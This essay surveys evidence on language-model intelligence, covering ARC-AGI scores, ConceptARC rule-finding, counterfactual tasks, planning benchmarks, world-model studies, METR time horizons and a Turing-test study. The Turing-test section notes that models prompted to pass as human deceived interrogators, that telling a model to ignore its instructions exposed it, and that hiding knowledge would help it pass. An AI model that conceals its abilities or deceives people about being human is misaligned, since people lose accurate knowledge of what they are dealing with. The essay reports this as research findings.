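ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but required solvers to combine several rules or apply them in sequence. A puzzle takes people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best contest entry of 2025 cost about $0.20 a puzzle. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2%. Much smaller systems that run offline then caught up. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

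ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal and has to work out everything else by trying things. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap, and later levels count for more. A system that finished only the first level of every game would score 6.7% if it matched the baseline, and about 0.4% if it took four times as many actions. The best model at launch scored 0.5%, so the models had made very little progress through the games.

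They were no better in May, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. In early September, within about six months of the benchmark's release, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

That score depends on the test set-up. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the same model 62.7% in the standard set-up. OpenAI had already complained about the standard set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Even in November, the best standard score was 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

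The more generous set-up seems the fairer comparison with human players, because people remember what they were just thinking without writing it all down. In that set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished.

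High scores can also come from training on similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how a developer could have a model write new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this for millions of puzzles. The report argues that something like this inflated scores on the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colours, although the prompt never mentioned ARC or the code. The trace shows that the model knew the format well, but not that it had seen the rules of the private puzzles.

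The private games in ARC-AGI-3 were designed to differ from the 25 public ones, but developers could still have trained models on large numbers of games they made themselves, and the scores can't show whether any did. Even a model that has practised on thousands of other games has to work out the rules of a new one, so the results are good evidence that the best models can infer unfamiliar rules within this format, but weaker evidence about problems outside it. The foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence, and it notes that the games, with their fixed mechanics and definite goals, lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

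### Right answers from unintended rules

A system can solve an ARC puzzle with a rule that the puzzle's designer never had in mind. To study this, a group including Melanie Mitchell created ConceptARC (*The ConceptARC Benchmark*, 2023). It has 480 test grids built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and each concept appears in many forms. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that GPT-4 did far worse than people on ConceptARC.

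In the 2025 follow-up, Beger and colleagues tested the reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked them for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. The researchers judged whether each rule fitted the examples and used the intended concept. o3 got 77% of the grids right when they were written as numbers, while people, who saw coloured images, got 73%.

The rules were less impressive. In one puzzle the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row, but Claude's rule was to take the rarest numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. Since the numbers are arbitrary codes for colours, this worked only by coincidence, and renumbering the colours could break it. When o3 could also run code, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people.

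That gap is less certain than it looks, because the researchers couldn't classify another 19% or so of the rules people gave for correct grids. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, people would have done about as badly as o3. It's unlikely that all of them were, but some probably were. People might also have used numerical shortcuts if they had seen numbers instead of colours, but nobody has tested this.

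The opposite happened when the models received images. Even with tools, o3 got only 29% of the grids right, but 40% of its rules captured the intended concept. Its score understated its grasp of the rules because it often understood the puzzle but failed to draw the answer.

An unintended rule that fits every example isn't necessarily wrong, and under a black-box definition of intelligence it matters only if it leads to mistakes on further cases. To look for such mistakes, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, and gave them to models with public weights. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

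If the model's errors had fallen at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles (0.635¹⁰), so it seems to have had a reliable rule for some of them. On most of the rest, it either had a partial rule or applied the right rule unreliably. It was best at finding the centre of something (83%) and worst at counting (33%) and comparing objects (36%). Stronger models might do much better, but Mondorf and colleagues didn't test the ones that lead the ARC leaderboard.

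### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Another way to tell a general procedure from a familiar routine is to change a convention the routine depends on. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, did this with what it called counterfactual tasks. One was addition in base 9, where the carry comes at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 47 + 38 is 86. The 7 and 8 make fifteen, which is one nine and six left over, so we write 6 and carry 1. A system that has only learned the usual routine will answer 85. GPT-4 was nearly always right in base 10 and much less accurate in base 9.

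Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched people on letter-string analogies. For example, if a b c changes to a b d, then i j k should change to i j l. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated the test with shuffled alphabets. If the alphabet begins g, t, a, m, k, then g t a changes to g t m, and t a m should change to t a k. People still did well, but the GPT models tested did much worse. In GSM-Symbolic (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple also altered school mathematics problems. Changing the numbers lowered models' scores, and adding an irrelevant remark lowered them much more.

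Webb and colleagues replied that problems with a shuffled alphabet also require counting positions, which language models did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did. This suggests it had understood the analogy but failed at the counting. Sam Musker and colleagues tested analogies that link words to patterns of symbols. The best models matched people in many versions of the task, but misleading details affected models and people differently.

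People would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, because they have practised it so little. A system whose score drops may therefore still have a general procedure. The drop shows that the system depends partly on practice, and its size suggests how much.

All of these experiments used models that are now old. Current models write out their steps and can often run code, which should help with the counting that GPT-4 got wrong. As the previous section described, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged syllogisms almost equally well with real and invented words. But in 2026, models still had trouble when researchers changed what the models had to do with a rule.

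In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the usual ARC examples and then five further tasks:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

Someone who understands the puzzle with the grey cells could probably do all of these. For example, if the output rows are green, red and yellow, the grey cells must have been on the right, on the left and in the middle, respectively.

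On public ARC puzzles, the models produced the correct grid 63% to 89% of the time, but completed all five tasks for only 21% to 58% of puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, no model completed all five tasks for more than 8%. GPT-5.4 also accepted 47% of the faulty human solutions to the new puzzles, although it caught nearly all of the computer-generated ones.

Part of the drop comes from requiring success on all five tasks, since a solver with a 90% chance of passing each independent task would pass all five only 59% of the time. The researchers also ran most models at low effort and didn't measure how ordinary people would do on the five tasks. They emphasise that models contradict rules they have correctly written as programs. On the public puzzles, only 21% of wrong answers given alongside a correct program agreed with that program. But a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct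 program, so this figure adds little to the fact that the models made mistakes. The low scores on new puzzles are better evidence that these models' grasp of a rule was fragile. The models that later mastered ARC-AGI-3 may be more robust, and the five tasks would be a good way to test this.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model's weights don't change while it solves an ARC puzzle, unless someone adds test-time training. Anything it learns about the puzzle's rule comes from the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given the prompt "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:" will continue with "maison". The examples in that prompt may only show the model which of its existing skills to use. When an ARC puzzle has a new rule, the model also has to work out the rule from the examples.

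Researchers understand one mechanism behind this ability well. Suppose a text contains the invented words "zimon glorp" and later "zimon" again. A pair of attention heads can predict "glorp" as follows:

1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the token after it. The position of "glorp" now holds the information that "zimon" came just before.
2. When the model reaches "zimon" again, a head in a later layer searches for positions whose previous token was "zimon". It finds "glorp".
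3. That head copies "glorp" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

The later head is an induction head. It works for words that never occurred together in training, so it is a small example of a procedure that doesn't depend on content. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that induction heads form during a short period of training, just when models become much better at using earlier text. Disabling these heads in small models removed most of the improvement, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

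A model can't solve an ARC puzzle by copying if the answer appears nowhere in the prompt, so it needs some representation of the rule. In 2024, Eric Todd and colleagues found such representations for simple tasks. They recorded the output of a few attention heads while a model read pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold". When they added the average of those outputs to the model's internal state during a new prompt without examples, the model began to produce opposites.

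Mondorf and colleagues looked for something similar in ARC-style puzzles. They recorded the internal state of Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read a puzzle's three examples, and tested whether puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar states. In the model's middle layers, a puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of a puzzle with a different one in 73% of comparisons, where chance would be 50%. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure was 72%. So the model represents something more abstract than the appearance of the grids, but the researchers didn't test whether it uses this information to answer.

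In-context learning can extend over a whole game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests guesses about a game's rules with short runs of actions, then writes confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files it can reread. The agent scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 contest without training its weights on the test games.

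### How much data should learning take?

Children learn to talk from far less language than LLMs receive. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a contest for models trained on small amounts of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or perhaps 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as much. Critics conclude that a system that needs so much text must learn in a different and less intelligent way.

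The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. A 13-year-old also learns from years of sight, touch and conversation, with a brain shaped by evolution, and doesn't know organic chemistry or dozens of languages. A model limited to a teenager's knowledge might need much less text, and the contest's results partly support this. In its first year, some entries trained on at most 100 million words did better on its language tests than models trained on trillions. But they had usually trained on the same text many times, and they had nothing like a child's wider understanding.

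Chen and colleagues, whose commentary in *Nature* treats human beings as the standard for general intelligence, accept that people learn from fewer examples than language models do. They deny that this counts against the models, because a person who takes much longer than others to become a chess master is still a chess master. The argument is right about chess, and also about intelligence if intelligence means what a system can do, since a master who learned slowly can do everything that one who learned quickly can.

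The reply fails if we accept Chollet's definition, which measures intelligence by how little practice and prior knowledge someone needs to learn a new skill. On that definition, the two masters are equally skilled, but the fast learner is more intelligent. The difference also matters in practice. If both take up an unfamiliar game, we should expect the fast learner to be ahead for some time, and an employer hiring for unfamiliar work would want to know which of them learned faster. Chen and colleagues could reject Chollet's definition, but the chess master example gives no reason to do so, since it only restates the view that skill is what matters.

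Even if we accept the definition, it is unclear how the models score, because they learn much less efficiently in training than in context. Training is very inefficient by human standards. In a small example, a network that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch on their puzzles got 18% of the test grids right with three examples of each puzzle, and needed 24 examples to reach 77%. In context, GPT-6 Astra learned most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than the median human tester, so it needed less experience than people did. Whether it was also more intelligent on Chollet's measure depends on how much it had already learned about games of this kind in training.

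## Can language models plan?

To finish a level of an ARC-AGI-3 game, a player has to work out the rules and then find a series of moves that reaches the goal. Finding the moves is planning, which means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. (Whether the goal has to be the system's own is a separate question, which comes up later.)

People often reach goals without planning. A commuter who drives home by the usual route may only be following a habit, in which each junction prompts the next turn. A visitor with printed directions is using a plan that someone else made. Both may take the same streets a good planner would choose, so we can't tell from one ordinary trip whether the driver planned it. A closed bridge would be a better test, because the habit and the directions would stop working, while a planner could predict where other turns lead and pick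 a new route.

### Blocksworld, with and without familiar words

Many tests of planning use Blocksworld, in which lettered blocks stand on a table or on one another. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes four actions: pick up a block from the table, put one down, unstack one from another block, and stack one on another. The solver can hold only one block at a time and can take a block only if nothing is on top of it.

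Suppose C is on A, and B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. It's tempting to move C out of the way and put A on B at once, since that achieves half of the goal. But B is then stuck under A, and we have to undo the move to get B onto C. A plan that works is:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

This problem has been in AI textbooks since the 1970s, so a language model could solve it from memory. Karthik Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues tried to control for this in PlanBench, a set of planning tests they released in 2022. In its "Mystery" version of Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "stack" becomes "overcome". "C is on A" becomes "C craves A". The prompt states all the rules in these words, and the plan becomes "feast C from A, succumb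 C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B".

The two versions have the same logic, and a conventional planning program does equally well on both. If a model scores lower without the familiar words, it was getting help from them. It may have been recalling Blocksworld solutions, or using its general knowledge that a block at the bottom of a pile can't move. As with addition in base 9, a moderate drop is compatible with a general ability, but a drop to almost zero is much harder to reconcile with planning.

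### From GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Early results weakened the case that language models can plan. GPT-4 solved about a third of PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld problems and almost none of the Mystery ones. In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, which solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the Mystery ones. It solved only about 24% of larger ordinary problems, with 6 to 20 blocks, and often produced plans for problems that had no solution. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), a later agent built on OpenAI's o3 recognised every impossible problem and solved 60% to 80% of the possible ones.

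PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, which is too few to challenge newer models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks. They gave the models no tools and used a separate program to check the finished plans. They also made a version of the problems with every name replaced by a random string.

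| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Random names don't fully rule out recall. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains, for example by identifying a puzzle about pushing things around a grid as Sokoban. If recognition explained its success, its total should have fallen more in the four domains it never recognised. But the total fell by seven in both groups, from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised domains and from 104 to 97 in the recognised ones.

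Gemini's lead over the conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, is less secure. It comes from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, in which the same pattern of actions repeats many times. In the other six, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini 156. The conventional planners also ran on a single processor core, typically for seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips. That difference could count against the models under the time limit in Sritriratanarak and Garcia's definition of planning, depending on whether we count time or computation.

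Success at Blocksworld is also weaker evidence of planning than it appears. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This routine solves any Blocksworld problem without comparing possible plans, though the solver still has to keep track of hundreds of blocks.

Finding the shortest plan is more demanding, at least in general. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on problems where they could calculate the minimum number of actions. If each goal block *b* has *d*(*b*) other blocks on top of it, and there are *n* goal blocks, the minimum is:

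C = Σ 2*d*(*b*) + 2(*n* − 1)

For example, suppose the goal is to put Y, the top block of one tower, on X, which is on the table under three other blocks. This takes eight actions: two to remove each of the three blocks and two to move Y. Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini found plans of the minimum length for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. It also found such plans when they disguised the problem as an abstract graph, though it began to fail on smaller problems.

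The formula is so simple because each goal block is in a different tower, so clearing one never affects another. A fixed routine of clearing and stacking is then optimal, and a model can find the shortest plan without weighing alternatives. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, the order of moves began to matter. Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, as before, but the share it solved in the fewest possible actions fell from 21% to 10%. So Gemini seems to have a good routine that it can carry out over very long sequences, and only a limited ability to find a better one when the routine isn't ideal. (The 21% also fits poorly with their statement that Gemini's successful plans kept strictly to the minimum, because it implies that only about a third of them did.)

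### Does a model need an outside checker?

Kambhampati has argued since the first PlanBench results that language models can't plan by themselves. He and his colleagues gave several reasons in a 2024 paper. An ordinary model does about the same amount of computation for each token however hard the problem is, so it can't search longer when a plan is harder to find. Instead, it approximately retrieves plans from its training text, and some of these happen to work. The model also can't filter out the bad plans, since GPT-4 accepted many faulty ones when his group asked it to check them.

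He concludes that a language model should suggest plans and a reliable program should check them. If the checker finds an error, it reports the error to the model, which tries again. With this kind of feedback, GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 ordinary Blocksworld problems but only 5 of 50 Mystery problems.

The argument about computation doesn't apply to reasoning models, which can write more steps for harder problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more reasoning tokens for the problems with random names, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536. Corrêa and colleagues used their checker only to mark the answers, so the models that did well found their plans without one.

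Kambhampati and his colleagues reply that developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, so the models may still rely on an outside checker, but during training. This is plausible, but it explains how a model learned to plan and gives no reason to deny that it can. A chess player who learned from a computer that pointed out every blunder can still play without the computer.

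He is right that a model's plans aren't guaranteed to work. Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and a user without a checker might not know which. But people's plans aren't guaranteed to work either, and nobody concludes from this that people can't plan. Reliability matters a great deal when deciding whether to use a plan, but it doesn't determine whether the system that made the plan was planning.

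When a language model produces a working plan after a few corrections from a checker, the model, not the checker, must be supplying most of the plan. A 30-step plan with three possible actions at each step has about 200 trillion possible sequences. The checker can reject bad ones, but a model that guessed blindly would almost never produce a good one.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Researchers have also looked for planning inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. They gave it a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". A model that chose one word at a time without planning the end of the line would rhyme only if a rhyming word happened to fit when it got there.

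Claude had picked in advance candidate words to end the line with. Before it wrote any of the second line, its internal state already contained activity representing "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", which doesn't rhyme. Across 25 poems, adding activity for a word made Claude end the line with that word about 70% of the time.

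These changes affected the words in the middle of the line as well as the last one. The model chose its earlier words to lead to a particular ending, which it would not do if it only linked each word to the next. The experiment also shows that a model can plan a little without writing any of the plan down. But the plan covered a single line, and the experiment doesn't show the model comparing several whole lines and choosing the best.

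### World models

A planner has to predict what its actions will do, so much of the debate about planning concerns whether language models have a world model, an internal representation that mirrors the structure of some domain. Kambhampati and his colleagues argued that language models can't produce correct plans by themselves partly because they lack one.

According to Millière and Buckner, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses that information. For instance, a model might record whether a noun is plural without that record affecting its choice of verb. The record would then meet the first condition but not the second. A representation must also be able to be wrong, which requires some account of what it is supposed to track.

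The best-known test of this idea used the board game Othello. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, in 2022, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained it to predict the next move in millions of games, written as lists of squares such as "F5, D6, C3". The moves were random but legal. Othello-GPT never received the rules or a picture of a board.
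2. They checked its predictions, of which only about 1 in 10,000 was illegal. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. That copy still predicted legal moves almost perfectly in games that began that way.
3. They trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to read the network's internal state and say whether each square was empty, black or white. It was right about 98% of the time, so the state carried information about the board.
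4. They altered the internal state until the probe reported a different colour for one disc. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that board. The network was therefore using the information.

This is strong evidence that a network can form a representation of a board just by predicting moves. However, in 2024 a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager found that Othello-GPT works out the board with many local rules, rather than the single rule that a person who knows Othello applies to every line on the board. Each local rule covers a narrow situation, such as a move on one particular square with certain discs beside it.

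The local rules still produce a mostly accurate board, which the network then uses, so it seems too strong to conclude from this finding, as some people do, that the network has no world model. The finding matters more for generalisation. A single rule for trapping discs covers new lines of play, but a collection of local rules may fail where a pattern was too rare in training to get its own rule.

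A transformer can give valid directions without having learned an accurate map, as Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in 2024. They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, and one that had learned from shortest routes almost always gave valid directions between two points. They then tested whether its outputs were consistent with any single map. If two routes end at the same junction, for example, the same onward turns should be possible from both. When they reconstructed the map implied by the model's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. Forcing a detour at 1% of turns cut the share of journeys it completed from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

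The detour corresponds to the closed bridge at the start of this section, and the model behaved more like the commuter than the planner. But a transformer trained on random journeys handled detours much better, so the weakness came partly from the training data. These were also small networks that learned a single task. A large language model may represent one domain well and another poorly.

In their *Nature* commentary, Chen and colleagues propose a much weaker criterion, that a system has a world model if it can answer what-if questions, such as what would happen to a glass or a pillow dropped on a tiled floor. Current language models meet it easily. The criterion is attractive because it is easy to test, but a model could answer this particular question from memory, since people have written so much about broken glass. Vafa and colleagues' test is also based only on outputs and could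 be seen as a stricter version of the same idea, since it uses thousands of what-if questions and measures whether the answers agree with each other. What-if questions are therefore a reasonable test of a world model if there are many of them and some are unusual.

### Tasks that take people days

Unlike puzzles, which have fixed rules and a small set of actions, real work requires plans that still succeed when something unexpected happens. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how well models do longer tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. Its main measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take human experts. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours, though the model itself usually finishes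 much faster.

METR fits a curve to a model's results, which can be written as:

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *k* is 1, the model should succeed on 20% of sixteen-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

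The 50% horizon has risen very quickly. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

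The time horizon estimates are uncertain, with a 95% range for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more in the January version of the task suite, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the doubling time. A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

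The time horizon is only indirect evidence of planning, because a task can take a person a long time for other reasons, such as looking things up. METR does exclude tasks that are long only because they are repetitive, so it counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is fixing a complicated system where each repair exposes a new fault, so a model has to keep revising its plan based on what it has already tried.

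Models do worse when nobody can check success automatically. The November update included a task in which models had to design new evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff judged none of the results good enough to use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark with internal data from OpenAI and Google on work that employees actually delegate. At 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon at Google. Faisal puts these real-world horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

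These figures are short partly because they are measured at an 80% success rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. But Naam compares the two kinds of task at the same success rate, so the gap between them suggests that ability on tidy, checkable tasks carries over only partly to ordinary work.

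Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude converted Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. No model could do this by recalling a finished translation, and the parts had to work together. But the goal was unusually clear, since the new program had to do what the old one did, and the old code supplied most of the design. Much of the work could also be split into smaller pieces. The project is therefore strong evidence that a model can carry out a long plan, but weaker evidence that it could have decided what to build.

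### Where does the system end?

Claude had help rewriting Bun, and METR tests models as agents with tools. A black-box definition of intelligence doesn't specify whether the system being judged is the model alone or the model together with its tools and other help.

The case for including a model's own notes is strong. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people use their memories. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind. Whether or not we accept that, nobody would say Otto can't plan a trip to a museum because he had to look up the address. A model that writes down a plan and rereads it later is in a similar position. Notes also make a large difference. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% horizon at probably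 15 to 40 minutes when it can't write out any steps, although the tasks differ from METR's.

Other tools do more of the planning themselves. A model that translates a delivery problem into formal language for the planner Scorpion Maidu has not planned, just as one that passes a sum to a calculator has not added. Whether a model that uses a tool has planned depends on which part of the job the tool does. If a program runs the model's code and returns an error message, it gives the model feedback about what happened, but the model still has to decide what to do next.

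It is even harder to tell how much of the planning a model has done when a person supervises it, because the person can do any part of the planning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. A supervisor who chooses the order of the work and notices each wrong turn does much of the planning, while one who only approves what the model proposes does almost none.

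We can measure a part's contribution by swapping it and leaving the rest alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which participants were randomly given either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked to make a training program run faster, with eight hours of active work each. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. Because assignment was random, the difference is probably due to the models. But we can't tell from this result how much of the planning either model did, because a better model could also help by carrying out a person's plan faster. To find that out for a project like Bun, someone would have to repeat the project with a supervisor who may answer questions about the goal but may not suggest the next step.

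## Is command of language a sign of intelligence?

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes proposed a language test for machines. He allowed that a machine might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it, but he thought it inconceivable that a machine could give "an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence", which he said even the dullest people can do. In his view, a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each thing it does, while human reason works in every kind of situation.

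Millière and Buckner quote this passage and observe that language models appear to challenge it. If a model can answer sensibly whatever people say to it, Descartes was wrong that no machine could do this. He may also have been wrong that doing it requires reason.

### Five minutes of small talk

The closest modern equivalent of Descartes's test is the game Turing proposed in 1950. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each round, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which was the person. Rounds lasted at most five minutes, and the median round contained eight messages.

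Jones and Bergen prompted each language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some rounds, they also gave the model the persona of a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, and GPT-4o without the persona.

| System | Persona | Rounds in which the interrogator took it for the human |
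|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

An interrogator who guessed would pick the machine as the human half the time, so a system passes if interrogators can't reliably do better than guessing. Both models passed when they had the persona. Llama's result was less consistent than GPT-4.5's, with students picking it as the human 45% of the time and online workers 65%.

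These scores are a poor measure of intelligence. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its weights, and it can hardly have made the model twice as intelligent. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it could write programs and explain chemistry, while ELIZA mostly repeated people's own words back to them. A perfect imitation of a person would win only half of the rounds, but GPT-4.5 won 73%, so it must have fitted the interrogators' idea of a human being better than the real people did.

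The interrogators also did little to test intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange or told the model to ignore its instructions. Not knowing something that any AI should know was another good clue that a player was human, so a model could improve its chances of passing by hiding what it knew.

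A machine could pass Descartes's test by answering sensibly, even if it was obviously a machine, so GPT-4o's 21% doesn't count against that model. But eight messages of small talk cover very little of "whatever is said". GPT-4.5's success in the game is therefore weaker evidence against Descartes than language models' answers to the much wider range of questions people now ask them every day.

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) argues that passing the imitation game mainly reflects how the judge reacted. He compares the game to a television cooking contest, where a judge who hates blue cheese may reject an excellent dish. He also describes a user who played Hamlet in a conversation with ELIZA. The program repeated an earlier comment, and it happened to fit the new context so well that the user saw the play in a new way. ELIZA had no understanding of *Hamlet*, so the insight must have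 come from the user.

Rapaport distinguishes credulous judges, who chat with a system and take its answers at face value, from incredulous ones, who probe for the abilities they think intelligence requires. He thinks language models have convinced the general public but not the experts. His list of missing abilities includes making and carrying out plans, revising beliefs and caring about truth. It was already doubtful when he wrote the list that models couldn't plan, since researchers had found Claude 3.5 Haiku choosing a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. Rapaport concedes that the models may come to have the abilities he lists.

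If we judge intelligence by such a list, conversation is useful mainly for examining a system. Turing had this use in mind too. Rapaport points out that Turing compared a version of his game without the human competitor to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". A good examiner asks follow-up questions that a student who has only memorised the answers can't handle.

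### Language without thought, and thought without language

Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguish *formal competence*, which is skill with the rules and patterns of a language, from *functional competence*, which is the ability to use language for something, such as reasoning, following a situation or working out what someone intends. "I had three marbles and gave away two, so I have four left" is perfect English but gets the arithmetic wrong, while "Three marble, give two, one have" is ungrammatical but gets it right. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, reports that Mahowald and colleagues paraphrase the distinction as being good at language and being good at thought. They judged that language models had mastered language but not thought.

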